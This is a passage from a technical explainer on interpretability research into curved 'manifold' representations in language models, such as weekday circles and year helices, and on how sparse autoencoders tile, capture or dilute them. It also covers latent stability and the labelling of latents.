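Many of the known kinds of curved sets come from two later studies. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) re-examined the circles and added examples from an OpenAI text embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. Bhalla and colleagues collected nine examples from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For most of these, they wrote a sentence template, varied one word or number in it, and applied PCA to the activations at the last token.

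| Concept | Model and layer | Source of the points | Reported shape | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, months | GPT-2 Small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Groups of SAE latents | Circle | Engels and colleagues |
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | Group of SAE latents | Circle | Engels and colleagues |
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | The same group | Open curve | Modell and colleagues |
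| Years | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | 199 template prompts | Helix | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Colours | OpenAI embedding model | Prompts with colour names | Loop of hues | Modell and colleagues |
| Colours | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | About 900 colour codes | Bowl, with hue running around it | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | 150 template prompts | Line | Bhalla and colleagues |
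| Age | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | 99 template prompts | Line | Bhalla and colleagues |

Bhalla and colleagues also list a tree for geography and one-dimensional shapes for formality, sentence length and political bias. Moving activations along several of the shapes changed the model's output smoothly.

The table lists years as a circle, an open curve and a helix, but the circle and the open curve describe the same activations. The difference comes partly from how many dimensions the researchers plotted. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's activations for weekdays and months in three dimensions instead of two, the circles also rose and fell along the third dimension.

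### Comparing a shape with its rivals

Judging the shape of such plots by eye is subjective. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared candidate shapes quantitatively. Their method starts from labels, such as each date's position $y$ in the year, scaled from 0 to 1. Each candidate shape specifies how far apart two labels should be. On a line, the distance is $|y_i - y_j|$, which puts 1 January and 31 December as far apart as possible. On a circle, the distance is the length of the chord between the two dates, which is almost zero for that pair.

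For each candidate, the method looks for a linear map $W$ from activation space to three dimensions that reproduces the required distances $d_{ij}$. It then measures the remaining mismatch, called stress, on activations that played no part in the fitting:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big(\|W x_i - W x_j\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

The held-out activations are essential because, for a model with 3,072 dimensions, $W$ has 9,216 adjustable numbers and could fit many shapes to a small sample. Randomising the labels is another check. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, this reduced the fit, measured as $-\log S$, from 2.17 to 0.47.

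Tiblias and colleagues tested how well seven shapes fit the activations of eight models, using questions about three people and the times at which they did something. Calendar dates fit a circle best in seven models and a closely related circular shape in the eighth. Durations fit a line with logarithmic spacing in all eight. Twentieth-century events fit a half circle in six models, and the other two answered only about 1 percent of those questions correctly.

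But competing shapes often had similar scores. For cities in Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and a flat map 1.93. Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to settle some rankings, and they suggest that several shapes may be valid at once in the same model. They also warn that their duration labels were logarithmically spaced, which could have produced the logarithmic result. The method can only rank shapes that researchers propose.

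The shape that best fits the activations also depends on the question in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, activations for birth dates form a circle at the token where the date appears. At the end of the prompt, they still form a circle if the question is who is oldest, but they split into clusters if the question is who was born in summer. The shape therefore describes activations at one position in one kind of prompt, and dates may not have a single shape.

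### What distance along a curve means

Modell and colleagues proposed a link between the geometry of a shape and the concept it represents. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. Their main assumption is that for nearby values, the cosine similarity between two representations depends only on this distance and falls as the distance grows.

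For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, geometry gives

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

If the cosine is about $1 - c\,d^2$ for values a small distance $d$ apart, the vectors are about $\sqrt{2c}\,d$ apart. Adding up these short steps gives a length along the curve that is proportional to the distance between the values, even if the curve bends sharply. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points may not be proportional, because the line cuts across the bends.

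Modell and colleagues estimated lengths along each curve by stepping between neighbouring points. For dates, these lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. Colours fitted a circle of hues only weakly. For years in GPT-2 Small, the points were in the right order, but recent years were too far apart to fit an evenly spaced scale. The correlation reached 0.99 when they measured each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. They adopted the scale after the evenly spaced one had failed, so it still needs a test on a model with a different release date.

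They also suggest why a one-dimensional concept might curve through many dimensions. Later layers read activations largely through dot products. If the values of $z$ lie along a straight line, a dot product can return only a multiple of $z$ plus a constant. If the curve also has coordinates for $z^2$ and $z^3$, a dot product can return any linear combination of $z$, $z^2$ and $z^3$, so a single step can compute more functions of $z$.

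### From co-occurrence to a circle

The similarities may come from text, through the co-occurrence table in Karkada and colleagues' theory. A small table with invented numbers shows how matching dot products to co-occurrences can produce a circle.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Summer** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Autumn** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
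| **Winter** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each season has a similarity of 2 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Four vectors with three coordinates each have exactly these dot products:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{spring} &= \sqrt{2}\,(1, 1, 0) & \text{summer} &= \sqrt{2}\,(1, 0, 1)\\
\text{autumn} &= \sqrt{2}\,(1, -1, 0) & \text{winter} &= \sqrt{2}\,(1, 0, -1)
\end{aligned}$$

For example, the dot product of spring and summer is $2 \times (1 + 0 + 0) = 2$, and the dot product of spring and autumn is $2 \times (1 - 1 + 0) = 0$. The first coordinate is the same for all four words, so it indicates only that the word is a season. The other two coordinates place the seasons a quarter turn apart on a circle, in calendar order.

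The coordinates come from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that multiplication by the table only scales. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) is scaled by a factor of 8 and gives the shared coordinate. The lists (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are a cosine and a sine wave sampled four times a year. Both have a factor of 4, and because the factors are equal, the points lie on a circle rather than an ellipse. The fourth list, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a factor of 0, so it contributes no coordinate.

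The circle depends on the cyclic pattern. If every pair of different seasons had a similarity of 2, the words would sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with no order among them.

With more words, faster waves also contribute. Karkada and colleagues found that similarity between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. If the decay distance is $\sigma$, on a scale where the year has length 2, wave $n$ has an amplitude proportional to

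$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

For $\sigma = 1$, the second wave is about half as large as the first, so a two-dimensional plot, which shows only the first wave, leaves out a sizeable part of the shape. This fits the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open loop, a curve whose ends bend towards each other without meeting. This may be why different researchers have seen a circle, an open curve and a half circle in data about years.

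The theory also explains why the circle of months remained after the deletion of all co-occurrences between months. The strength of the main waves grows with the number of seasonal words, and the deletion changed at most 144 entries of a table with 25,000 rows. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect this arrangement of related features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that toy models place correlated features at right angles when they have room and close together when they don't. With still less room, the models merge the features into their main shared component.

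In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia data, PCA on which months appear in each passage gives a circle even without a trained network. In their larger autoencoders, the months lost their circular order and moved closer to right angles with one another, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept theirs.

Co-occurrence can't explain the circles in networks trained on modular addition, where no two numbers appear together more than once. The circles are value-coding features, like the map of cities. The network represents a sine and a cosine because it computes with them. When Prieto and colleagues kept only those coordinates, the network still answered 94 percent of questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 3 percent when they removed only those coordinates.

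They propose checking whether any ordered shape matches how often the features occur together. This test is hard to apply to weekdays because both explanations predict calendar order. GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the arithmetic, which favours co-occurrence, at least as the origin of its circle. Mistral and Llama may have started from the same circle and learned to use it for arithmetic.

### Adding manifolds together

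A full account of activations also has to describe what happens when several curved features are present at once. Bhalla and colleagues call their answer an additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept $i$ has its own manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$, and an activation is the sum of one point from each of the few manifolds in use:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present. They offer this as a model to reason with and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

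The sparse-sum account is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. Each point on a ray is a multiple of one direction, so $m_i = a_i v_i$ with $a_i \ge 0$, and the formula becomes a sum of scaled directions.

The definition requires bounded manifolds, so each ray must stop at some maximum length. This makes no practical difference, since no activation is infinitely long. An on/off feature has a simpler manifold, a single point.

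For a circle, the point is $m = b + r\cos\theta\, e_1 + r\sin\theta\, e_2$, where $b$ is the centre, $r$ the radius, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ two perpendicular directions. The angle $\theta$ represents the day. Features still add, and only a few are present at once, but a feature can now vary in ways other than length.

Modell and colleagues use a related formula that separates the two kinds of variation. Each feature contributes $\rho\, v$, where the number $\rho$ is the feature's intensity and $v$ is a vector of length 1 that can move along a curve. This describes the cone that Engels and colleagues saw, where direction represents the day and length represents the intensity.

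It also meets Olah's two conditions for a linear representation, addition and scaling. Engels and colleagues accept Olah's reply that a feature with several dimensions can be linear. In the current version of their paper, they split the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that activations are sparse sums of features. They dispute only the first.

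The reply settles a dispute about words, but it also makes "linear" a much weaker claim. Any seven points fit in a flat space of six dimensions, so we learn almost nothing from the fact that the weekdays lie in some subspace. The more substantive claims are that the subspace is small and that the feature adds and scales, and experiments can test all of these. The dates form a circle for one question and clusters for another, perhaps because the model represents the season as a separate feature, in which case addition still holds.

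### How much the word "manifold" claims

In mathematics, a manifold is a continuous set that looks like ordinary flat space near any of its points. Researchers, however, measure a limited number of activations, usually after projecting them into a few dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues concede that their use of "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

Template prompts make a clean curve more likely. Every sentence in the temperature example has the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and only the number changes, so there is little variation for PCA to pick up except differences due to the number. Temperatures also appear in recipes and medical notes, and we can't tell from the template prompts whether those activations lie on the same curve. The circles from SAE groups don't depend on a template, although Engels and colleagues plotted the components in which the circles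 were clearest.

Ordinary weekday activations gather at the corners of a heptagon, with gaps between them. To test whether Mistral can represent positions in those gaps, Engels and colleagues gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the activations for early phrases moved towards the previous day and those for late phrases towards the next, so the model can represent at least some positions between the days.

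A smooth curve shows that similarity changes gradually along a sequence, but not that the model has a variable that it moves along the curve. According to Karkada and colleagues' theory, evenly spaced words will form smooth waves under PCA if their similarity depends only on the distance between them.

Projection can also hide structure. In the embedding model, Modell and colleagues usually had to discard all but the first few components to make distances along the curve match simple distances between dates or colours. The discarded components often had clear structure of their own, which they attribute to similarities in meaning that a plain calendar or colour wheel leaves out.

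## How a sparse autoencoder represents a curved set

An SAE needs several latents to reconstruct a curve such as the weekday circle, and those latents can represent it in more than one way. Bhalla and colleagues defined the main ways and then checked which ones occur in trained SAEs.

### One circle, two sets of latents

On a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the activation at angle $\theta$ is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A latent's value can't be negative, so each axis needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, east and west for the first axis and north and south for the second. If each template equals its direction and the biases are zero, east has the value $\cos\theta$ when that is positive, west has the value $-\cos\theta$ when that is positive, and north and south do the same with $\sin\theta$. The reconstruction is then exact at every angle.

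The SAE could also use eight latents spaced 45 degrees apart. A point that lies $\varphi$ degrees past one of these directions is a sum of that direction and the next one, in the amounts

$$\frac{\sin(45^\circ-\varphi)}{\sin 45^\circ} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin 45^\circ}$$

| Angle | Four axis latents | Eight ring latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | east 1 | 0° latent 1 |
| 20° | east 0.94, north 0.34 | 0° latent 0.60, 45° latent 0.48 |
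| 45° | east 0.71, north 0.71 | 45° latent 1 |
| 100° | north 0.98, west 0.17 | 90° latent 0.81, 135° latent 0.25 |
| 200° | west 0.94, south 0.34 | 180° latent 0.60, 225° latent 0.48 |

In both sets, at most two latents are active at a time, but each axis latent is active on half of the circle and each ring latent on only a quarter. The ring latents' values add up to 1.05 on average, compared with 1.27 for the axis latents, so the ring incurs a smaller sparsity penalty.

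A real encoder can't produce the ring's values exactly, because its formula gives each latent a rounded bump over its arc, while the exact values form a pointed one. If each latent fires within 45 degrees of its own direction, the best fit gets the length of the reconstruction wrong by up to 16 percent. If each fires within 67.5 degrees, two or three are active at a time and the error falls to 4 percent, so some overlap between neighbours helps even here.

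### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ latents such that

$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold. A circle has $k_{\mathcal{M}} = 2$, although a single angle gives the position on it. The group has to be small, and the same group has to work for every point.

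An SAE that uses more latents than this for a manifold can assign different latents to different parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, the sets of active latents at different points are nearly disjoint. In dilution, these sets overlap substantially, but no group of $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ or fewer latents accounts for the manifold.

The ring of eight is close to shattering, since points 90 degrees or more apart share no active latent. The axis latents don't quite meet the definition of capture, because there are four of them for a two-dimensional space. They are as close as an SAE can get on this circle, since two latents with non-negative values can't rebuild a full circle around the origin.

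The definition fits better if all the points share a component that lifts the circle off the origin, as the four seasons did in the earlier example. Three latents at right angles to one another, each at the same angle to the shared component, can rebuild every point with non-negative values if the circle's radius is at most about 0.71 times the length of the shared component.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose that the manifold lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions and that exactly $k$ decoder directions span this space. Suppose also that no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine larger in size than $\mu$, where

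$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

If the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most $\lambda$, an idealised encoder using the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. The incoherence condition, which prevents other latents in the dictionary from substituting for the right group, limits $\mu$ to 1/3 for a manifold in two dimensions, 1/5 in three and 1/7 in four.

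We can infer little about trained SAEs from the theorem. Its idealised encoder picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what is left of the activation, whereas a real encoder computes all the values in one step. The condition must also hold for the whole dictionary. Opposite latents, such as east and west, violate it because their cosine is −1, and so do the near-parallel latents that feature splitting produces.

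### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues tested which regime occurs using data they built from known manifolds. They made six variants of each of eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They rescaled the 48 shapes to the same average size and placed them in random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.

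To score capture, Bhalla and colleagues picked, one at a time, the latents whose directions best explained a shape's own contribution. They then measured how much of the contribution's variance these latents' values alone reconstructed. The score was highest when the SAE had a budget of about four active latents, and fell with fewer or more. The researchers call the result shattering at low budgets, capture at middle budgets and dilution at high budgets, where many redundant latents fire for each point.

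The peak at four is hard to interpret. The four shapes in a data point together occupy 10.5 dimensions on average, so a budget of four allows about one active latent per shape, which is too few to serve as coordinates. A high score doesn't rule out tiling either. Four latents that fire one at a time around a circle, each covering a quarter of it, would explain 82 percent of its variance. A separate analysis of which latents fire together found the clearest groups at budgets of about 8 to 16, closer to the number needed for coordinates.

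The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model. Its 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, and 128 are available. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as needing more dimensions than are available, so by their definition the benchmark has no superposition, although its randomly placed shapes still interfere with one another.

### The same test on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five types: the standard SAE with a sparsity penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of for each token, JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, and Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Of the 25 SAEs they list, 16 met their requirement of explaining more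 than 85 percent of the variance.

Bhalla and colleagues did not find compact capture. As they added latents to the group for a manifold, the explained variance rose gradually and levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the manifold's space has dimensions. They therefore place current SAEs in the dilution regime. Their curve is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so one type could still capture a particular manifold well.

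They also plotted tuning curves, a tool from neuroscience that shows how strongly a unit responds at each position along a quantity. For the years manifold, they plotted the curves of the top ten latents of each SAE. Most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit of the year, with a peak every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

The last-digit latents don't fit tiling well, although Bhalla and colleagues present these curves as evidence of it. A latent that fires for 1903, 1913 and 1923 responds at scattered points along the whole curve instead of covering one stretch of it. Together with the decade latents, it describes a year as a sum of two parts, much as "red" and "circle" describe a red circle. The sparse-sum account would predict this.

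The weekdays are a clearer case. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle, ran them through each SAE and coloured every point by its most active latent. Different latents were most active near different days.

### The shapes a latent can detect

The borders between these weekday patches varied with the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) had derived such differences from the encoders' formulas. It defines a latent's receptive field as the set of activations on which the latent can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK SAEs, it also depends on the competing latents and consists of pyramid-shaped sectors, which separate activations by angle.

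A half-space cuts a single arc from a circle, so a ReLU latent can cover one run of consecutive weekdays. On a straight line, a half-space contains everything past some point, so a latent can detect either end but never the middle alone. For example, temperature forms a line in Llama. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the Bhalla study by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, shows one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of this line and another, for extreme heat, that fires at the other.

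Hindupur and colleagues tested the consequences on clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, a straight line could separate some clusters from the rest, but not all of them. They scored the best latent for each cluster by F1, which is high only when the latent activates on most of the cluster's points and few others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored a perfect 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't.

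In another test, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 of the 128 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained more than 80 percent of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, because it uses the same number of latents for every input. The other SAE types adjusted the number of latents to the cluster. Both tests used concepts that never occur together, so they didn't include the additive mixing in Bhalla and colleagues' model.

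Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents depend on distance from learned points rather than on a dot product. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such points can't separate concepts that occur together, because each point represents a whole combination. Seven weekdays and ten colours would need 70 points, one for each pair, while an additive dictionary could represent them with 17 directions. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62 percent of the variance.

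### How many latents one manifold can absorb

If the ring had 24 latents instead of eight, the average sum of their values would be 1.006, compared with 1.05 for eight and 1.27 for the four axis latents. No set of latents can bring it below 1, so adding latents keeps reducing the sparsity penalty, but by less and less. Michaud and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs used dozens of latents to represent the circle.

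This could be a problem for large dictionaries. If tiling a common manifold more finely lowers the loss by more than representing a rare feature does, new latents will go to the manifold. Michaud and colleagues turned this into a model of how an SAE allocates its latents. Feature number $i$, in order of frequency, occurs at a rate proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

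$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE needs ten times as many latents to represent five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where one very common feature was a manifold and the rest were on/off, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions had a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and those trained on the higher-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss stopped falling. The value of $\alpha$ is much less certain. They estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make $\alpha$ negative in their formula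 and put the SAEs in the harmless regime.

The problem disappeared when the data points varied in their distance from the origin, which is the paper's best argument against it. With distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis.

In the hand-worked circle, a ring latent needs a threshold to stop it from firing outside its arc, and the threshold is right for only one radius. A latent that fires within 45 degrees of its direction at radius 1 fires within 69 degrees at radius 2 and doesn't fire at all at radius 0.5. The axis latents have no threshold, so they work at every radius. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle widens with intensity, so axis latents may also suit real manifolds better than ring latents.

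Michaud and colleagues looked for fine tiling in Gemma Scope by measuring the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. With 24 latents evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.97. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a higher cosine, but in the one SAE they examined further, these neighbours never fired. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but it doesn't rule out coarser rings, because with eight latents the cosine would be only 0.71, which wouldn't stand out.

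Opposite pairs occur in real SAEs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They scored each pair of latents by multiplying the cosine between their templates by the cosine between their decoder directions, so two latents that are opposite in both respects score close to 1. In both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9.

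To check whether training causes dense latents, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace that these latents span from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. An SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had dense latents again. Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and one pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. The SAE represents each of these quantities, which vary in both directions along a line, with just two latents, so SAEs do not represent every continuous quantity by dilution.

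### Finding the latents that belong together

If a manifold is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find the group before seeing the shape. Engels and colleagues did this by clustering decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire on the same activations, using the Ising model, which physicists developed for interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability $p(s)$, whose logarithm has one term for each latent and one for each pair:

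$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents, and it is zero if they are independent given the state of all the others. Suppose latents for trains and for weekdays often fire together, but only because both subjects appear in timetables. If another latent detects timetables, the coupling between the first two can be near zero.

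Couplings can also be negative, since two latents that tile the same manifold may never fire together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring sign, and then use PCA to check that the values in each group vary in only a few dimensions. They expect mostly positive couplings under capture, mostly negative under shattering and a mixture under dilution.

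In the hand-worked ring of eight latents, with the exact values, 8 neighbouring pairs can fire together and the other 20 pairs can't, so most of the couplings would be negative. Among the four axis latents, four pairs can fire together, but east and west can't, and nor can north and south. Even this compact solution would therefore have couplings of both signs, so the signs alone aren't enough to identify dilution without considering the size of the group.

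Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how closely two latents are related. They took the three best latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) and checked whether each measure grouped the latents by manifold. The clearest groups came from Ising couplings and from a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. The cosine between decoder directions and the correlation between the latents' values both failed.

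Latents for one shape can point in very different directions, as Monday and Thursday do on the idealised weekday circle. The east and north axis latents have a cosine of 0, and the east and west latents have a cosine of −1.

But the test covers only nine latents from three very different concepts, and clustering by cosine did find the circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 Small. Grouping latents by co-activation can also miss members. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b by how often two fired on the same token, as a share of the tokens on which either fired. One group in Gemma responded to the number words from "two" to "ten". The latent for "one" rarely fired together with the others, so the method left it out, even though its direction was the closest match to one trained to detect number words.

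Clarke and colleagues also found that such groups became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. They conclude that co-occurrence happens mainly in small SAEs with coarse latents. Another possible explanation is that a wider SAE divides a manifold into narrower pieces, so fewer latents fire together. A method that identifies groups only by co-occurrence would then miss the group even though the manifold is still there.

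Bhalla and colleagues also ran their method on a full BatchTopK SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a manifold they hadn't known about for how uncertain a measurement is in scientific writing. They still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that contribute to several manifolds blur the signal.

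### Where the arrangement is stored

These results complicate Mendel's argument that the placement of feature directions contains information that a list of features leaves out. The argument holds for a tiled circle, because the eight ring directions are themselves arranged in a circle, so replacing them with random directions would lose the order.

When a sparse autoencoder captures a circle, you can learn almost nothing about the order of points around it from the latents' directions. East and north are perpendicular, and any other perpendicular pair would work as well once later layers adjusted to it. The circle appears only in how the latents' values change together, with one rising as the other falls. A complete description would have to include these joint patterns, which are missing from a list of separate latents and from a table of cosines.

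Trained SAEs seem to be somewhere in between, so co-activation and decoder directions both matter. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the circle from a known group of weekday latents, projecting the activations onto the span of the group's decoder directions worked better than any other method they tried, including using the latents' values as coordinates. Co-activation helps to find the group, and the decoder directions then help to show its shape. The failure of pairwise cosines in the grouping test therefore doesn't show that the directions are uninformative.

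### Does geometry explain unstable dictionaries?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could cause this. Latents can tile a curve in many equally good ways, and each training run may settle on a different one.

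In support, they report that different SAEs had dissimilar decoder directions but similar patterns of values on the points of a given manifold. This is weak evidence about why the directions differed. As they note, any SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve the geometry, so the patterns should agree whatever the cause.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides better support. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs, differing only in their starting weights, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if one of that SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52 percent of latents recurred in nearly every run and about 10 percent in almost none. The unstable latents didn't recur individually, but together they spanned a similar subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues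 reproduced the effect with artificial features. Features with their own directions almost always recurred, while those confined to a shared plane recurred in about a quarter of the runs.

But the unstable subspace is much larger than any of the manifolds found so far. Its effective dimension was about 60 percent of the 768 available, or more than 450. Rotating a tiling of a circle also wouldn't make its latents count as unstable, because the threshold is a cosine of 0.7. When a ring of eight latents is rotated, each latent is at most 22.5 degrees from the nearest original one, which gives a cosine of at least 0.92. For the four axis latents, the angle is at most 45 degrees and the cosine at least 0.71. Rotation could push evenly spaced axis latents below the threshold only in three or more dimensions.

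The design of the SAE also affects how many latents are unstable. On the same GPT-2 activations, 0.3 percent of latents were unstable in a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty, compared with 9.8 percent in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. Because the activations were the same, their geometry alone can't explain the difference. The standard SAE reconstructed the activations less well, however, explaining 83 percent of the variance compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE.

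Lim and colleagues tested a related prediction on TopK SAEs, mostly for the small model Pythia-70m, and found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where each direction goes. Crowding was the best single predictor that a latent would recur. In pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was in the more crowded region 82 percent of the time.

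The recurring latents also fired on largely the same tokens as their matches in other runs. The median correlation was 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. Lim and colleagues used the same order of training data in every run, which probably made matches easier to find, but their result is still evidence against the idea that tiles slide freely along a manifold. It is compatible with tiles settling where the data is concentrated, as seven latents might settle on the seven days of the week.

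Manifolds may well explain some of the instability, but there is little evidence that the most unstable latents are pieces of important concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents respond mostly to surface details such as word fragments, and that removing them harms the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

### Does it explain poor labels?

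Bhalla and colleagues make a similar claim about the descriptions that researchers or language models write for latents. They argue that only the whole group of latents has a meaning, so anyone who inspects one latent alone will find no meaning or a false one.

A group of weekday latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small gives partial support. Clarke and colleagues found seven latents in it that each respond to one day, plus an eighth that fires together with them. Examining the group together shows that the eighth marks weekday names with no space before them. Someone who labelled it from its strongest examples alone would mistake it for another Tuesday latent.

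The other seven can be labeled accurately without knowing the group, and Clarke and colleagues found that most latents in their groups made sense individually. In a Gemma group for phrases such as "some of" and "all of", the latents also combined predictably. Both fired on phrases in between, and their relative strength shifted steadily from "many of" to "almost all of". The labels for the cold and heat latents in Llama are correct but don't show that both latents belong to one temperature scale. Goodfire also describes such labels as locally accurate, a milder claim than the paper's.

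Labels can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to manifolds, as Heap and colleagues showed with SAEs trained on random-weight models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the latents did not recur from run to run.

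## What the value of a latent measures

In a standard SAE, a latent's template and bias define a flat boundary in activation space. The latent's value is the activation's distance past that boundary multiplied by the template's length. In the small example at the start, latent 3 had the template (3, 4), which has length 5, and a bias of −20, so its boundary lies 4 units from the origin. The activation (3, 4) lies 5 units from the origin in the template's direction, which is 1 unit past the boundary, so the latent's value is 1 × 5 = 5.

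A latent has the same value for every activation at the same distance past its boundary. In a 4,096-dimensional space, that value fixes one coordinate and leaves the other 4,095 free.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs use a threshold only to decide whether a latent is active. An active latent keeps its whole dot product, so its value jumps from zero instead of rising gradually. In a TopK SAE, the threshold varies between tokens because it depends on how strongly the other latents respond.

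### Four readings

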